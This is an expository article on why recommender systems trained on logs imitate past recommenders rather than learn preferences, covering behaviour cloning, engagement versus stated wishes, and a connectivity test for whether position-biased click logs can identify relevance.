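# Recommender systems that predict clicks but miss preferences: tests and remedies for new users, new items and unstable sessions

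## What a recommender's log records and what a model copies from it

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. The items might be songs on a streaming service, videos in a feed, products in a shop or exercises in a learning application. Engineers usually build a recommender by training a statistical model on past behaviour to predict what a person will do next from what they have done so far. The system then shows the items with the highest predicted scores.

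Such a model can predict the records well without learning what anyone prefers. Preference here means how a person would value an item if they considered it, whether or not they clicked it. People click only on what they see, and an earlier recommender chose much of what they saw. A model that reproduces that recommender's choices will therefore predict many of the clicks. How serious this problem is depends first on what the records contain.

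### The log

A recommender's log records what it showed, to whom, in what position, and how each person responded. Each entry covers one impression, which here means one showing of one item to one person. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2023), in *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*, a survey of 43 papers, instead use the word for a whole list of items on a screen. The response may be a click, a purchase, a skip, or the share of a song or video played. Researchers call such behaviour implicit feedback when they treat it as evidence of preference. Explicit feedback is a direct judgement, such as a rating or a press of the "like" button. The impressions and responses of one visit make up a session.

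Real logs seldom hold all of this. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest public logs, contains 4.79 billion events from one million users of the streaming service Yandex Music over about eleven months. Each listening record gives the user, the track, the time, the track's length, the percentage played, and whether the event was organic, meaning that the person found the track independently of the service's recommendations. Recommendations account for 48.74% of the listens and 42.30% of the likes. The record omits the track's position on the screen and the other tracks on offer at that moment. *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), a smaller industrial dataset, includes each recommendation list's position on the screen, its length, and its items in order, even for lists from which the person picked nothing.

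Many public datasets lack impressions. Amazon-style data, for example, record only the items that people interacted with, so *LoopMemGR* (2026) reconstructed impressions for an experiment on such data. It trained a simulator on half of the users and used it to generate lists for the other half. It labelled an item "clicked" if it matched the person's next recorded interaction and "skipped" if it did not. No customer saw those lists, so a "skip" in the reconstructed log does not mean that anyone rejected the item.

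A recommendation log can also cover only a small part of what people did. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, compared 11,440 clicks with the recommendation lists logged on the same day and found 11.29% of the clicks in those lists. Most clicks came through headlines, category pages, the home feed and other routes. This percentage does not measure how good the recommendations were, but anyone who infers readers' interests from such a log is missing most of their clicks.

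### Two decisions behind every click

Behind each click on a recommended item lie two decisions. The system chose to show the item, and the person chose to respond. The earlier recommender whose choices of what to show produced the log is the logging policy ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for any rule that turns a situation into an action). Exposure is the outcome of those choices, i.e. which items came before which people. For one person in one situation,

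P(shown and clicked) = P(shown) × P(clicked | shown).

The first factor on the right is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy showed the item. Methods that reweight a log to correct for exposure depend on it. The second factor describes the person's response, which reflects position as well as preference, because people notice and click items in prominent positions more often regardless of merit (position bias).

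Suppose that in 100 comparable visits, a hypothetical music service plays song A 10 times and song B 50 times, and that listeners like A 3 times and B 5 times. B gets more likes in total, but A has a much higher rate of likes per play, 30% against 10%. A third song that the service never played has no likes, but that is not evidence that listeners would dislike it. Its propensity is zero, so the product of the two factors is zero whatever listeners would have thought of the song.

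It is still common to treat every item without a click as rejected. Pérez Maurera and colleagues distinguish items the system never showed from items it showed but the person ignored, and report that researchers disagree even about the ignored ones. Some read an ignored item as disliked, others as neutral, and others as possibly liked.

The news site Upworthy tested several headlines for the same article on randomly divided readers, so a difference in click rates between two headlines cannot come from a recommender's guess about which readers would like which one. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) use these tests alongside ordinary logs of news and short videos, but caution that the ordinary logs mix the effects of creator, period and recommender exposure.

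Several people and systems may also jointly decide what is shown. In educational software, a course designer fixes a syllabus, a teacher assigns problem sets, the program selects the next problem, and the learner follows, skips or goes back. Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, calls the combined result a sequencing policy and points out that a test of next-activity prediction measures agreement with that policy. The test does not measure whether the recommended exercise would help the learner.

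### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is training a model to reproduce recorded choices without modelling why anyone made them. The term comes from robotics and control, where the choices are made by an expert, such as a human driver. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe it as learning a mapping from what the expert observed at each moment to what the expert did, using all the recorded pairs. They trace it back to 1964.

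A recommender that learns to predict the next item in a log has the same form. The observation is the person's history and the circumstances of the visit, and the action is the next item. The model clones the logging policy when that policy picked the item, and clones the person when they searched for it.

Some engineers deliberately train a model to copy an existing recommender. *GReF* (2025) first trains its model on the order in which an existing recommender displayed items, before any training on clicks, because clicks and likes are sparse, while a mature system's ordering already reflects expert rules and contextual information. This seems a sensible way to start training, but it limits what the model can learn. In *GPR* (2025), engineers at Tencent describe this limit for an advertising recommender. A model trained only on the likelihood of logged sequences learns only from what the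 historical policy produced, so it keeps imitating past decisions even when better ones were available. The model can also copy biases in the log. *MELODI* (2026) trains an industrial ranking model on purchases among displayed products without correcting for exposure or position, and warns that the model can inherit and perpetuate both biases.

Research on imitation found two ways in which cloning fails, and both carry over to recommenders.

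#### Errors that grow away from the recordings

When a driving model trained to copy an expert drifts slightly off the expert's line, it reaches a position the expert never occupied. The recordings contain no correction for that position, so the next error is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a model that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting alone. The total grows with T² because each step carries a chance of roughly ε of a first mistake, and if the model never recovers, it gets all the remaining steps wrong too. With ε at 1% and 20 steps, the expected number of mistakes on the expert's own path is 0.2, while the bound for the model acting alone is 4.

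Their remedy, DAgger, lets the model act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation that arises, and retrains the model on the answers. Later theory qualified both the problem and the remedy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case, querying the expert this way is no better than cloning, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) observes that experiments favouring DAgger typically did not isolate the effect of the training loss. T²ε is therefore a bound on the possible error and does not predict how a given system will perform.

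In a recommender, the drift occurs through the person's history. When a new model shows something the old system would not have shown, the person's reaction enters the history that the model uses to choose the next item. If the logging policy never followed jazz with a podcast, the log has no examples of what people do after that, and the model's next prediction is a guess. There is also no expert to ask, so the nearest substitute is to show the item and see what the person does.

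The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live comparison of two versions of OneRec, a recommender built by the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Both were trained on about the same number of samples of user feedback. The first version used only feedback on videos that the older pipeline had shown, while the second also used feedback on videos that OneRec had shown. Compared with the previous OneRec model, video views fell by 0.901% and comments by 4.982% with the first version, whereas views rose by 0.716% and comments by 6.392% with the second. Time spent in the app rose with both.

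The result fits the theory but is not a clean test of it, because the model was trained with reinforcement learning from feedback rather than pure cloning. The team also could not obtain the older pipeline's propensities and used the current model's probabilities instead, so the two versions differed in more than the situations they covered. Training a system on its own output carries other risks too.

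#### Copying a correlate of the choice

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the other failure with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It fits the recordings almost perfectly but drives badly, because braking causes the light to come on and not the reverse. Held-out recordings do not expose the error, since the light and the braking occur together there too.

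They also cite driving experiments in a realistic video game that compared models with and without the car's recent path as an extra input. The model with the extra input predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered 145 units of distance, against 269 for the other model, and had about twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common form of this confusion, in which the misleading correlate is the expert's previous action and the model mostly repeats it.

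The equivalent in a recommender is a model that predicts the next item from the last one. If a music service tends to queue songs by the same artist one after another, a model that predicts "same artist again" will do very well on the log, including held-out parts of it, whether or not the listener wanted another song by that artist. The driving experiments show that better prediction of held-out records can go with worse performance in use. This does not prove that recommenders fail in the same way, but it does make a good score on logged data weak evidence by itself.

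### Separating the system's choice from the person's response

If two decisions produce each record, a model can learn them separately. Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*, do this in ARGUS, a recommender for Yandex's music service. They treat a user's history as a series of events, each consisting of a context c (for instance the device, and the part of the app in which the event took place), an item i and a feedback f (for instance a skip, a like or the time listened). S stands for the history up to the previous event. The model learns two probabilities at once:

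P(item = iₜ | history = Sₜ₋₁, context = cₜ)

P(feedback = fₜ | history = Sₜ₋₁, context = cₜ, item = iₜ)

The first expression is next-item prediction. On a recommendation page, the logging policy picked the item, so a model that learns to predict it is learning to imitate that policy. In search or browsing, the person picked the item, so the same expression captures organic behaviour, which carries information about preference. The model can distinguish these cases from the context. The second expression takes the item as given and predicts how this person will react to it, so how often the system tends to show that item no longer matters. Multiplying the two expressions gives the joint probability of the item and the reaction, which is the product from the two-decisions formula with the factors kept separate.

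Earlier sequential recommenders commonly trained only on positive interactions, learning to predict the next like from the likes so far. Khrylchenko and colleagues object that this conflates the chance that a user sees an item with the chance that the user likes it. In the example of the two songs above, B received five of the eight likes, so a model that predicts the next like ranks B first, even though listeners liked A three times as often as B when they heard it. The skips that would have corrected the ranking are missing from the training data.

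The separation has limits. The feedback model learns only from items that the system showed or the person sought out, and it extrapolates to everything else. A person may skip an item because they dislike it or because a phone call interrupted them. The second expression is closer to preference than the first, but it still predicts behaviour.

In a live randomised comparison with the existing service, ARGUS raised total listening time by 2.26% and the likelihood that a user likes a recommended track by 6.37%. Khrylchenko and colleagues call this the largest gain from any deep-learning system on the platform. The comparison can't show whether separating the two decisions caused the gain, because the model's size, the length of the history and the training scheme all changed together. Earlier models of this type on the service had at most 18.9 million parameters in the part that processes the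 history and used at most 1,024 past events, while ARGUS had 126 million and used 8,192.

Offline tests suggest that the other changes mattered a good deal. They measured ARGUS's improvement over the production ranker in how often it placed the better received of two neighbouring impressions first. Lengthening the history from 512 to 8,192 events raised that improvement from 1.01% to 2.77%. Removing pre-training cut it from 2.32% to 1.17%, but this removed both objectives, and no reported test removes only one. An earlier upgrade, which merged two kinds of feedback into one history under the old training scheme, had already raised the likelihood of likes by 5.00%. I can therefore conclude only that the decomposition is sound as probability and that its own share of the live gain is unknown.

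### Where the log is thin

A model that has copied the logging policy may do tolerably well for a regular user and a popular item, because the old choices were often reasonable for them. It has much less evidence to rely on for new users, new items and volatile sessions. Cold start means that a user or an item has little or no recorded history. A volatile session is a visit in which what the person wants is unclear, changes quickly or departs from their history. Exploration means showing items partly to learn about them or about the person, not only because they have the highest predicted score, and it can supply some of the missing evidence.

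Averages over all traffic can hide a drop in views of new videos. When Kuaishou let OneRec-V2 handle every request from a separate 1% group of users, likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its Lite version.

### Reading an offline score

Most comparisons of recommenders take place offline, on a log, and many report a score called NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places). The tester hides an item that the person went on to choose or receive, asks the model for a ranked list, and looks for the hidden item in it. With a single correct item at rank k, the score is

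1 / log₂(k + 1)

for k from 1 to 10, and zero if the item is further down. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 2 about 0.63, rank 3 exactly 0.5 and rank 10 about 0.29. Where several items count as correct, as in the tests of Ploshkin and colleagues on a full day of listening, the score adds up the discounted values and divides by the highest total possible, so its values are not comparable with those of the single-item case.

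Published figures are averages over many test cases, so a score of 0.5 can mean that the model always ranked the hidden item third, or that it ranked the item first half of the time and missed the top ten otherwise. The hidden item counts as correct only because it came next in the log, regardless of who chose it.

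## Choosing what to recover: clicks, satisfaction or stated wishes

Offline tests usually measure how well a system predicts clicks, plays or purchases, so a system can score perfectly without giving users what its builders intended. The builders have to choose the target first, because every later test and correction depends on that choice.

Preference leaves no direct trace in a log, so something observable has to stand in for it. There are six common candidates.

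| Target | What it measures | How much of it there is | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest in a title or picture | Plentiful | Misses everything after the click; favours clickbait and prominent positions |
| Watch or dwell time | How long attention lasted | Plentiful | Long items, slow readers, autoplay and compulsion all raise it |
| Later return | Whether the service seemed worth another visit | One delayed outcome per visit | Habit also brings people back; hard to credit to any one item |
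| Explicit rating | Judgement of an item after trying it | Sparse | Only some people rate, and only what they chose to try |
| Survey satisfaction | Judgement of an item or visit, on request | Very sparse | Depends on the wording and on who answers |
| Stated wish | What a person wants to see in general | A few sentences per person | Vague, quickly out of date, and shaped by self-image |

### Clicks and reading time

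A reader clicks on a headline before reading the article, so the click reflects only the reader's response to the headline. Lu, Zhang and Ma (2018), in *Between Clicks and Satisfaction*, found that clicks on online news did not match readers' preferences, which they measured at several phases of reading. In a follow-up user study on mobile devices, *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, readers said which topics interested them and then received lists of articles of varying quality. They reported a lower preference for the low-quality articles. A model based only on a reader's topics of interest would miss that difference.

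Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, estimated how much misleading clicks and purchases reduce a recommender's performance. They counted a news click as a false positive if the reader left within 10 seconds, and a book purchase as one if the buyer rated the book below 3 out of 5. They trained the same recommender with and without the false positives and tested both versions on the remaining, "clean" interactions. Including the false positives lowered NDCG for the top 20 recommendations by 11.77% on the news data and 8.81% on the book data. Because the same cutoffs defined the clean test set, the experiment shows how much performance falls when a model is trained on one target and tested on another, but not whether 10 seconds is the right cutoff.

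A fixed cutoff on reading time also penalises short articles and fast readers. *User Modeling with Click Preference and Reading Satisfaction for News Recommendation* uses each reader's reading speed instead. That makes time a better measure of attention, but people may still regret reading an article they gave their attention to.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that aims to benefit its users but observes only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). Items arrive one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, after food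 that is hard to stop eating.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested. After each item its interest survives with probability q; once interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. For someone who visits at all,

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

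expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the person kept consuming afterwards. The reflective self foresees both and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Take a hypothetical video service with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the service | q | p | Expected items per visit | Expected net benefit |
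|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit to the user and the other halves it. Average session length doesn't show this difference. If the service keeps raising p, visits lengthen to 15 items, and then the person abruptly quits.

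Moreishness is not always harmful, because content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable. If each item's value in the original version increases with p, as v = 3 + p, the net benefit rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, where visits average 6.2 items. Longer visits leave the user worse off only beyond that point.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content must either be more moreish (more likely to keep users consuming on impulse) or hold interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case can occur without any impulsive behavior, for instance when a service offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

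They also prove when maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If p never exceeds a small number α, and every item's average value lies within β of some v₀, the loss of benefit is at most

2β × (expected items per visit under the most beneficial content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and visits of five items, the loss is at most about 1.2, while the benefit is roughly 10. Raising engagement is therefore a reasonable goal when items are similar in value and easy to stop consuming. A reference library probably fits that description better than an endless video feed.

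The model assumes that people's reflective preferences should take priority. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* shows how much that assumption matters, using experiments that compared recommendations for what people actually wanted with recommendations for what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Whether momentary enjoyment or later judgement should count for more is a value judgement that the builder cannot settle with more data.

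The same result supports using later return as a target. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of people who come back provides information that session length does not. However, the experiments measured an inclination to return, and actual returns also depend on habit.

### The price of steering by behaviour

If an algorithm serves the impulsive self by default, a determined user could try to retrain it by refusing the tempting items. Shirali (2025) models what this requires in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. The reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, the impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm maximises total engagement. The algorithm cannot initially identify the user's type, and some users really do prefer the tempting items.

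One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose this person listens to 10 songs on average after accepting the singer and 4 after accepting calm music. Even if they always accept calm music, they have to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the more engaging recommendation. Each refusal also gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

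The effort therefore benefits only users who plan far enough ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm, while those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, but it becomes considerably shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit, such as an extra click on a button. These results apply to an idealised algorithm that responds optimally to known user strategies, so they can't be used to estimate how many sessions a listener would need on a real service. They do make logs harder to interpret, since a listener may skip a song they would have enjoyed in order to influence future recommendations.

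### Engagement against what people say they want

The most direct comparison comes from an audit of Twitter in February 2023. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

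Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the algorithm's choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Engagement was thus a weak guide to stated wishes in general and misleading for political tweets. The study surveyed volunteers at a single point in time, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also judged tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling.

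Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A feed built on stated wishes could therefore reinforce people's existing views, at least when it has so few tweets to choose from. In a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without that increase in like-minded content.

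In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with how often posts from accounts the person followed expressed them and how strongly the "For You" feed promoted them.

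Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on its type. Likes and reposts agreed with people's values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People who argue with posts they object to may therefore cause the system to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism that still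 needs a causal test, and their data on personal engagement are thin, with 961 events from 149 people. The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts do not support such a general claim.

Another approach is to let people write down what they want. Bonsai, a system from Princeton, uses a language model to turn a written description into a feed on the social network Bluesky. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) studied 15 people who used the system over several weeks and built 36 feeds. Participants reported finding posts they would otherwise have missed and keeping out posts they disliked. One was glad to be able to like or reply without worrying about how this would affect future recommendations, the burden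 that Shirali models.

The effort discouraged others. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, five were satisfied with their initial feed and made few changes, and six found their first feed inadequate and abandoned or replaced it. With 15 volunteers and no comparison group, the study shows that some people can direct a feed in words, but not how many would or whether they would be better off.

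### The case for behavioural data

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because statements have few consequences for the speaker and may not predict what people do. Respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Self-image can affect answers too. In the Bonsai interviews, one participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health but felt it was "wrong" to write that down, since others had to live through it. Other participants could not describe their sense of humour or the kind of post they wanted to avoid, though skipping a post requires no such description.

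Survey answers are also scarce. Suppose a service with a million visits a week asks about one visit in 200, and one person in ten answers. It gets 500 answers, enough to estimate the share of satisfied respondents to within about 4 percentage points. That may be adequate for judging the whole service, but most users and items will have no answers. If satisfied people are more likely to reply, the estimate will be too high no matter how many answers arrive.

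Few critics of engagement ranking propose to discard behavioural data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. Such a model extends a few answers to millions of items, but it learns from the people who responded, so the selection bias in who responds carries over into the ranking.

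The evidence favours learning mostly from users' behaviour and using their stated preferences to find where that behaviour misleads. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a similar use of surveys, which they consider too sparse to optimise directly but sufficient to show what kind of content a platform has.

### Pairing a target with a check

A team can put this into practice before training anything.

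1. **Write down the primary target.** It should name a quantity in the log and the kind of value it stands for. A music service might choose the probability that a listener likes a track, given that the track played.

2. **Choose a second signal that fails for different reasons.** Dwell time is a poor check on clicks, because compulsion can inflate both. A one-question survey after randomly chosen visits is better, as is return some weeks later. In the 2023 preprint of the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues describe a method that uses the timing of people's returns to infer whether recommendations served their reflective preferences. If survey answers also train the model, some must stay out of training, or the check is no longer independent.

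3. **Compare the two signals whenever the system changes.** If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, engagement deserves less weight. Satisfaction by session length is informative too. In the two-selves model, satisfaction that rises with length and then falls points to content that is both valuable and moreish. Asking people how long they had meant to stay gives a rough measure of the excess, which was five items per visit in the third version of the video service above.

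4. **Record where the signals disagree.** The record should list new users, new items and volatile sessions separately, and should keep replies apart from likes. It should also give the number of answers and the decision taken. One entry might be: "Listening up 3%; visits rated worth the time down 4 points among first-week listeners; 3,000 answers per version; release held."

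## Checking whether the log can reveal preferences

Suppose a team is trying to estimate the chance that a person wants an item once they notice it. It can't do this with some logs, however many clicks they contain. The team can check whether its log is one of these before training a model, using only the record of which items appeared where.

Most of the research is about web search, where the items are documents and the situation is a query. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) that the same model applies to recommendations if a description of the person or page replaces the query.

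### One set of clicks, two explanations

According to the examination hypothesis, a person clicks on an item if they notice it and want it. If o is the chance of noticing the item and r the chance of wanting it once noticed,

P(clicked | shown) = o × r.

In the simplest version, the position-based model, o depends only on the position, and r only on the item and the person. The search literature calls r relevance. Although r excludes position bias, it still measures an inclination to click, so even a perfect estimate of r can't show whether the recommendations leave people better off.

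A hypothetical service shows item A only in the first position, where 30% of people click it, and item B only in the second, where 18% do. If everyone notices the first position, then o₁ = 1 and r for A is 0.30. At least two explanations fit the clicks on B.

| Chance of noticing the second position (o₂) | r for A | r for B | Predicted clicks on B | Preferred item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 18% | B |
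| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 18% | A |

More traffic of the same kind would measure the 30% and the 18% more precisely, but both explanations would still fit. To tell them apart, the service has to show A in the second position too. If 15% of people click it there, o₂ is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 and B is the preferred item. If 27% click it, o₂ is 0.9 and A is preferred. The assumption that people always notice the first position doesn't affect the order. If they noticed it only 80% of the time, r would be 1.25 times as high for both items.

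The service also needs about 1,200 impressions of each item in the second position for the gap between 18% and 15% to be twice its standard error. For the gap between 27% and 18%, it needs about 170 per item.

Sometimes a plausible assumption makes the extra test unnecessary. If people notice the second position no more often than the first, and 35% of them had clicked B there, B would have to be the preferred item. With only 18% clicking B, the same assumption isn't enough to determine which item they prefer.

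### The connectivity theorem

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to logs of any size. In the paper, a bias factor is anything that affects whether a person notices an item, such as its position or display format. Relevance is identifiable if every combination of o and r that reproduces the click probabilities gives the same r, up to a constant multiplier, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

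The theorem uses a graph with one node for each position, or for each combination of bias factors. A link joins two nodes if the same item features appear in the log under both. These features are all the inputs the model uses to predict relevance, r, so in a recommender they include information about the person. Relevance is identifiable if and only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of links joins every node to every other.

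The proof has two halves. For the first, suppose a rival explanation, o′ and r′, predicts the same clicks as the true o and r. For every item x that appeared under bias factor t,

r(x) × o(t) = r′(x) × o′(t), and so o′(t) / o(t) = r(x) / r′(x).

If an item appeared in both the first and second positions, the ratio o′/o must be the same for both, because it equals r(x)/r′(x), which has a single value for that item. If another item appeared in the second and third positions, the third must have that ratio too. In a connected graph, repeating this step shows that the ratio is the same for every position and therefore for every item, so r′ can differ from r only by a constant multiplier.

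For the second half, we assume the graph splits into two parts with no item in common. If we multiply r by any positive number in one part and divide o by the same number there, the predicted clicks stay the same, but the items in that part move up or down relative to all the others. In the example, B and the second position form a separate part. Multiplying r for B by 5/9 and o₂ by 9/5 turns the first explanation into the second.

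The multiplier is the same for every item in a part, so it does not change their order. A team with a disconnected log can therefore still compare items within each part.

The theorem assumes that the probability of a click equals o × r. Trust bias breaks this assumption because people click highly placed items partly because they trust the system to put good items first. For example, even if everyone notices both positions, trust could add 10 percentage points to the click rate of whichever item is first.

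| Item | True r | Clicks in first position | Clicks in second position | r under the product model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 12% | not shown | 0.12 |
| D | 0.08 | not shown | 8% | 0.12 |

Item A links the two positions, so the graph is connected. The product model estimates that people notice the second position two-thirds as often as the first. It gives C and D the same score, although people are four times as likely to want D. Chen and colleagues leave trust bias to future work. They also assume that the model fits the click probabilities perfectly, which is impossible with a finite log.

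### Running the check

The check itself needs no clicks and no trained model.

1. **List the bias factors.** Each combination that occurs in the log becomes a node. The number grows quickly: in an example from Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations.
2. **Collect the appearances.** For each distinct set of item and person features, list every node under which it appeared.
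3. **Join the nodes on each list.** The theorem counts a link even if it rests on a single impression, but in practice it is sensible to require enough impressions on both sides to estimate a click rate.
4. **Count the separate parts.** If there is only one, r is identifiable under the assumed click model. If there are several, record which items belong to which part, and do not use differences in r to rank items from different parts.

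Chen and colleagues ran the check on TianGong-ST, a public log from the Chinese search engine Sogou. With position as the only bias factor, the graph was connected, because some queries recurred with their results in a different order. When they added each result's display type, the number of factors rose to 20,704 and the graph split into 2,900 disconnected parts.

Each added bias factor makes the model of what users notice more realistic, but it also makes the graph less likely to be connected. Chen and colleagues also tested two collections of real search documents, from Yahoo and Istella, with simulated clicks. Both graphs were connected when position was the only factor. Adding 20 randomly assigned context types disconnected the Istella graph, and adding 200 disconnected the Yahoo graph.

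Standard training doesn't reveal this problem, because it returns one value for each o and r even when many would fit. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead train a model to produce a probability distribution for each value. On simulated clicks, the distributions from their best method were centred on the true position effects, while a conventional model underestimated the effects for the first three positions.

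However, they point out that their training objective can, in theory, shrink each distribution to a single point, so the widths are only a rough guide to uncertainty. The model also treats o and r as independent, although in the example above any increase in o₂ requires a decrease in r for B. The distributions therefore cannot replace the connectivity check.

### Repairing a disconnected log

Chen and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, node intervention, moves selected items to new positions. A graph with K parts needs only K − 1 moves, though the service must repeat each one often enough to measure a click rate. Earlier methods often shuffled results at random across all queries, which disturbs many more people.

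Some moves are more informative than others. With N impressions in each of two positions, the variance of the error in comparing them is proportional to

(1/N) × [1/(r × o₁) + 1/(r × o₂) − 2].

With o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 0.5, the bracket equals 8 for an item with r = 0.30 and 98 for one with r = 0.03, so the less popular item would need about 12 times as many impressions for the same precision. The algorithm therefore uses rough initial estimates of o and r to find the set of moves that connects the graph with the fewest impressions. Even that set requires a live experiment in which some people will see a poor item near the top. A service also cannot move an item between some bias factors, such as the context in which a person arrives.

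Node merging, the second repair, needs no new data, but it assumes that people are equally likely to notice items under two similar bias factors, one from each part. If they are not, the error in relative relevance can be as large as the difference between the two true chances, divided by the shared estimate. Merging the two positions in the example would set o₂ to 1 and r for B to 0.18. If the true o₂ were 0.5, the correct r for B would be 0.36, and merging would wrongly rank A first.

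Chen and colleagues applied three standard methods of correcting for position bias in a fully simulated test with a graph in two parts. All three fitted the click probabilities almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with true relevance at only 0.58 to 0.83, compared with 0.52 without any correction. One well-chosen move raised these correlations to between 0.98 and 1.00, and merging raised them to 0.975. Merging did less well on a graph in four parts, where it had to treat positions as equivalent even though people noticed them at quite different rates.

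The gains were much smaller on the Yahoo and Istella documents with 5,000 simulated context types. Merging raised NDCG@10 on the test queries from 0.741 to 0.745 for Yahoo and from 0.682 to 0.684 for Istella. Correction without merging did no better than no correction. A guarantee thus requires connectivity, but restoring it may improve the final ranking very little.

### Two-tower models and overlapping features

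Many companies correct for position bias with a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks trained together. One, the relevance tower, scores the item for the person or query. The other, the bias tower, scores the position and other bias factors. The usual version adds the scores and converts the sum into a probability:

P(clicked | shown) = σ(position score + relevance score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

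After training, the service ranks items by the relevance score alone. Because the model adds scores instead of multiplying probabilities, the ambiguity is a constant that can move from one score to the other. Hager and colleagues show that the connectivity condition is otherwise the same if each item has its own relevance score.

Most two-tower models calculate relevance from features, which can make it unnecessary to swap items between positions. Suppose two jazz tracks have nearly identical features, but one appeared only in the first position and the other only in the second. If small differences in features can change relevance only slightly, most of the difference in clicks must come from position. Hager and colleagues prove that relevance is approximately identifiable, up to an added constant, when items with similar features connect all the positions in this way.

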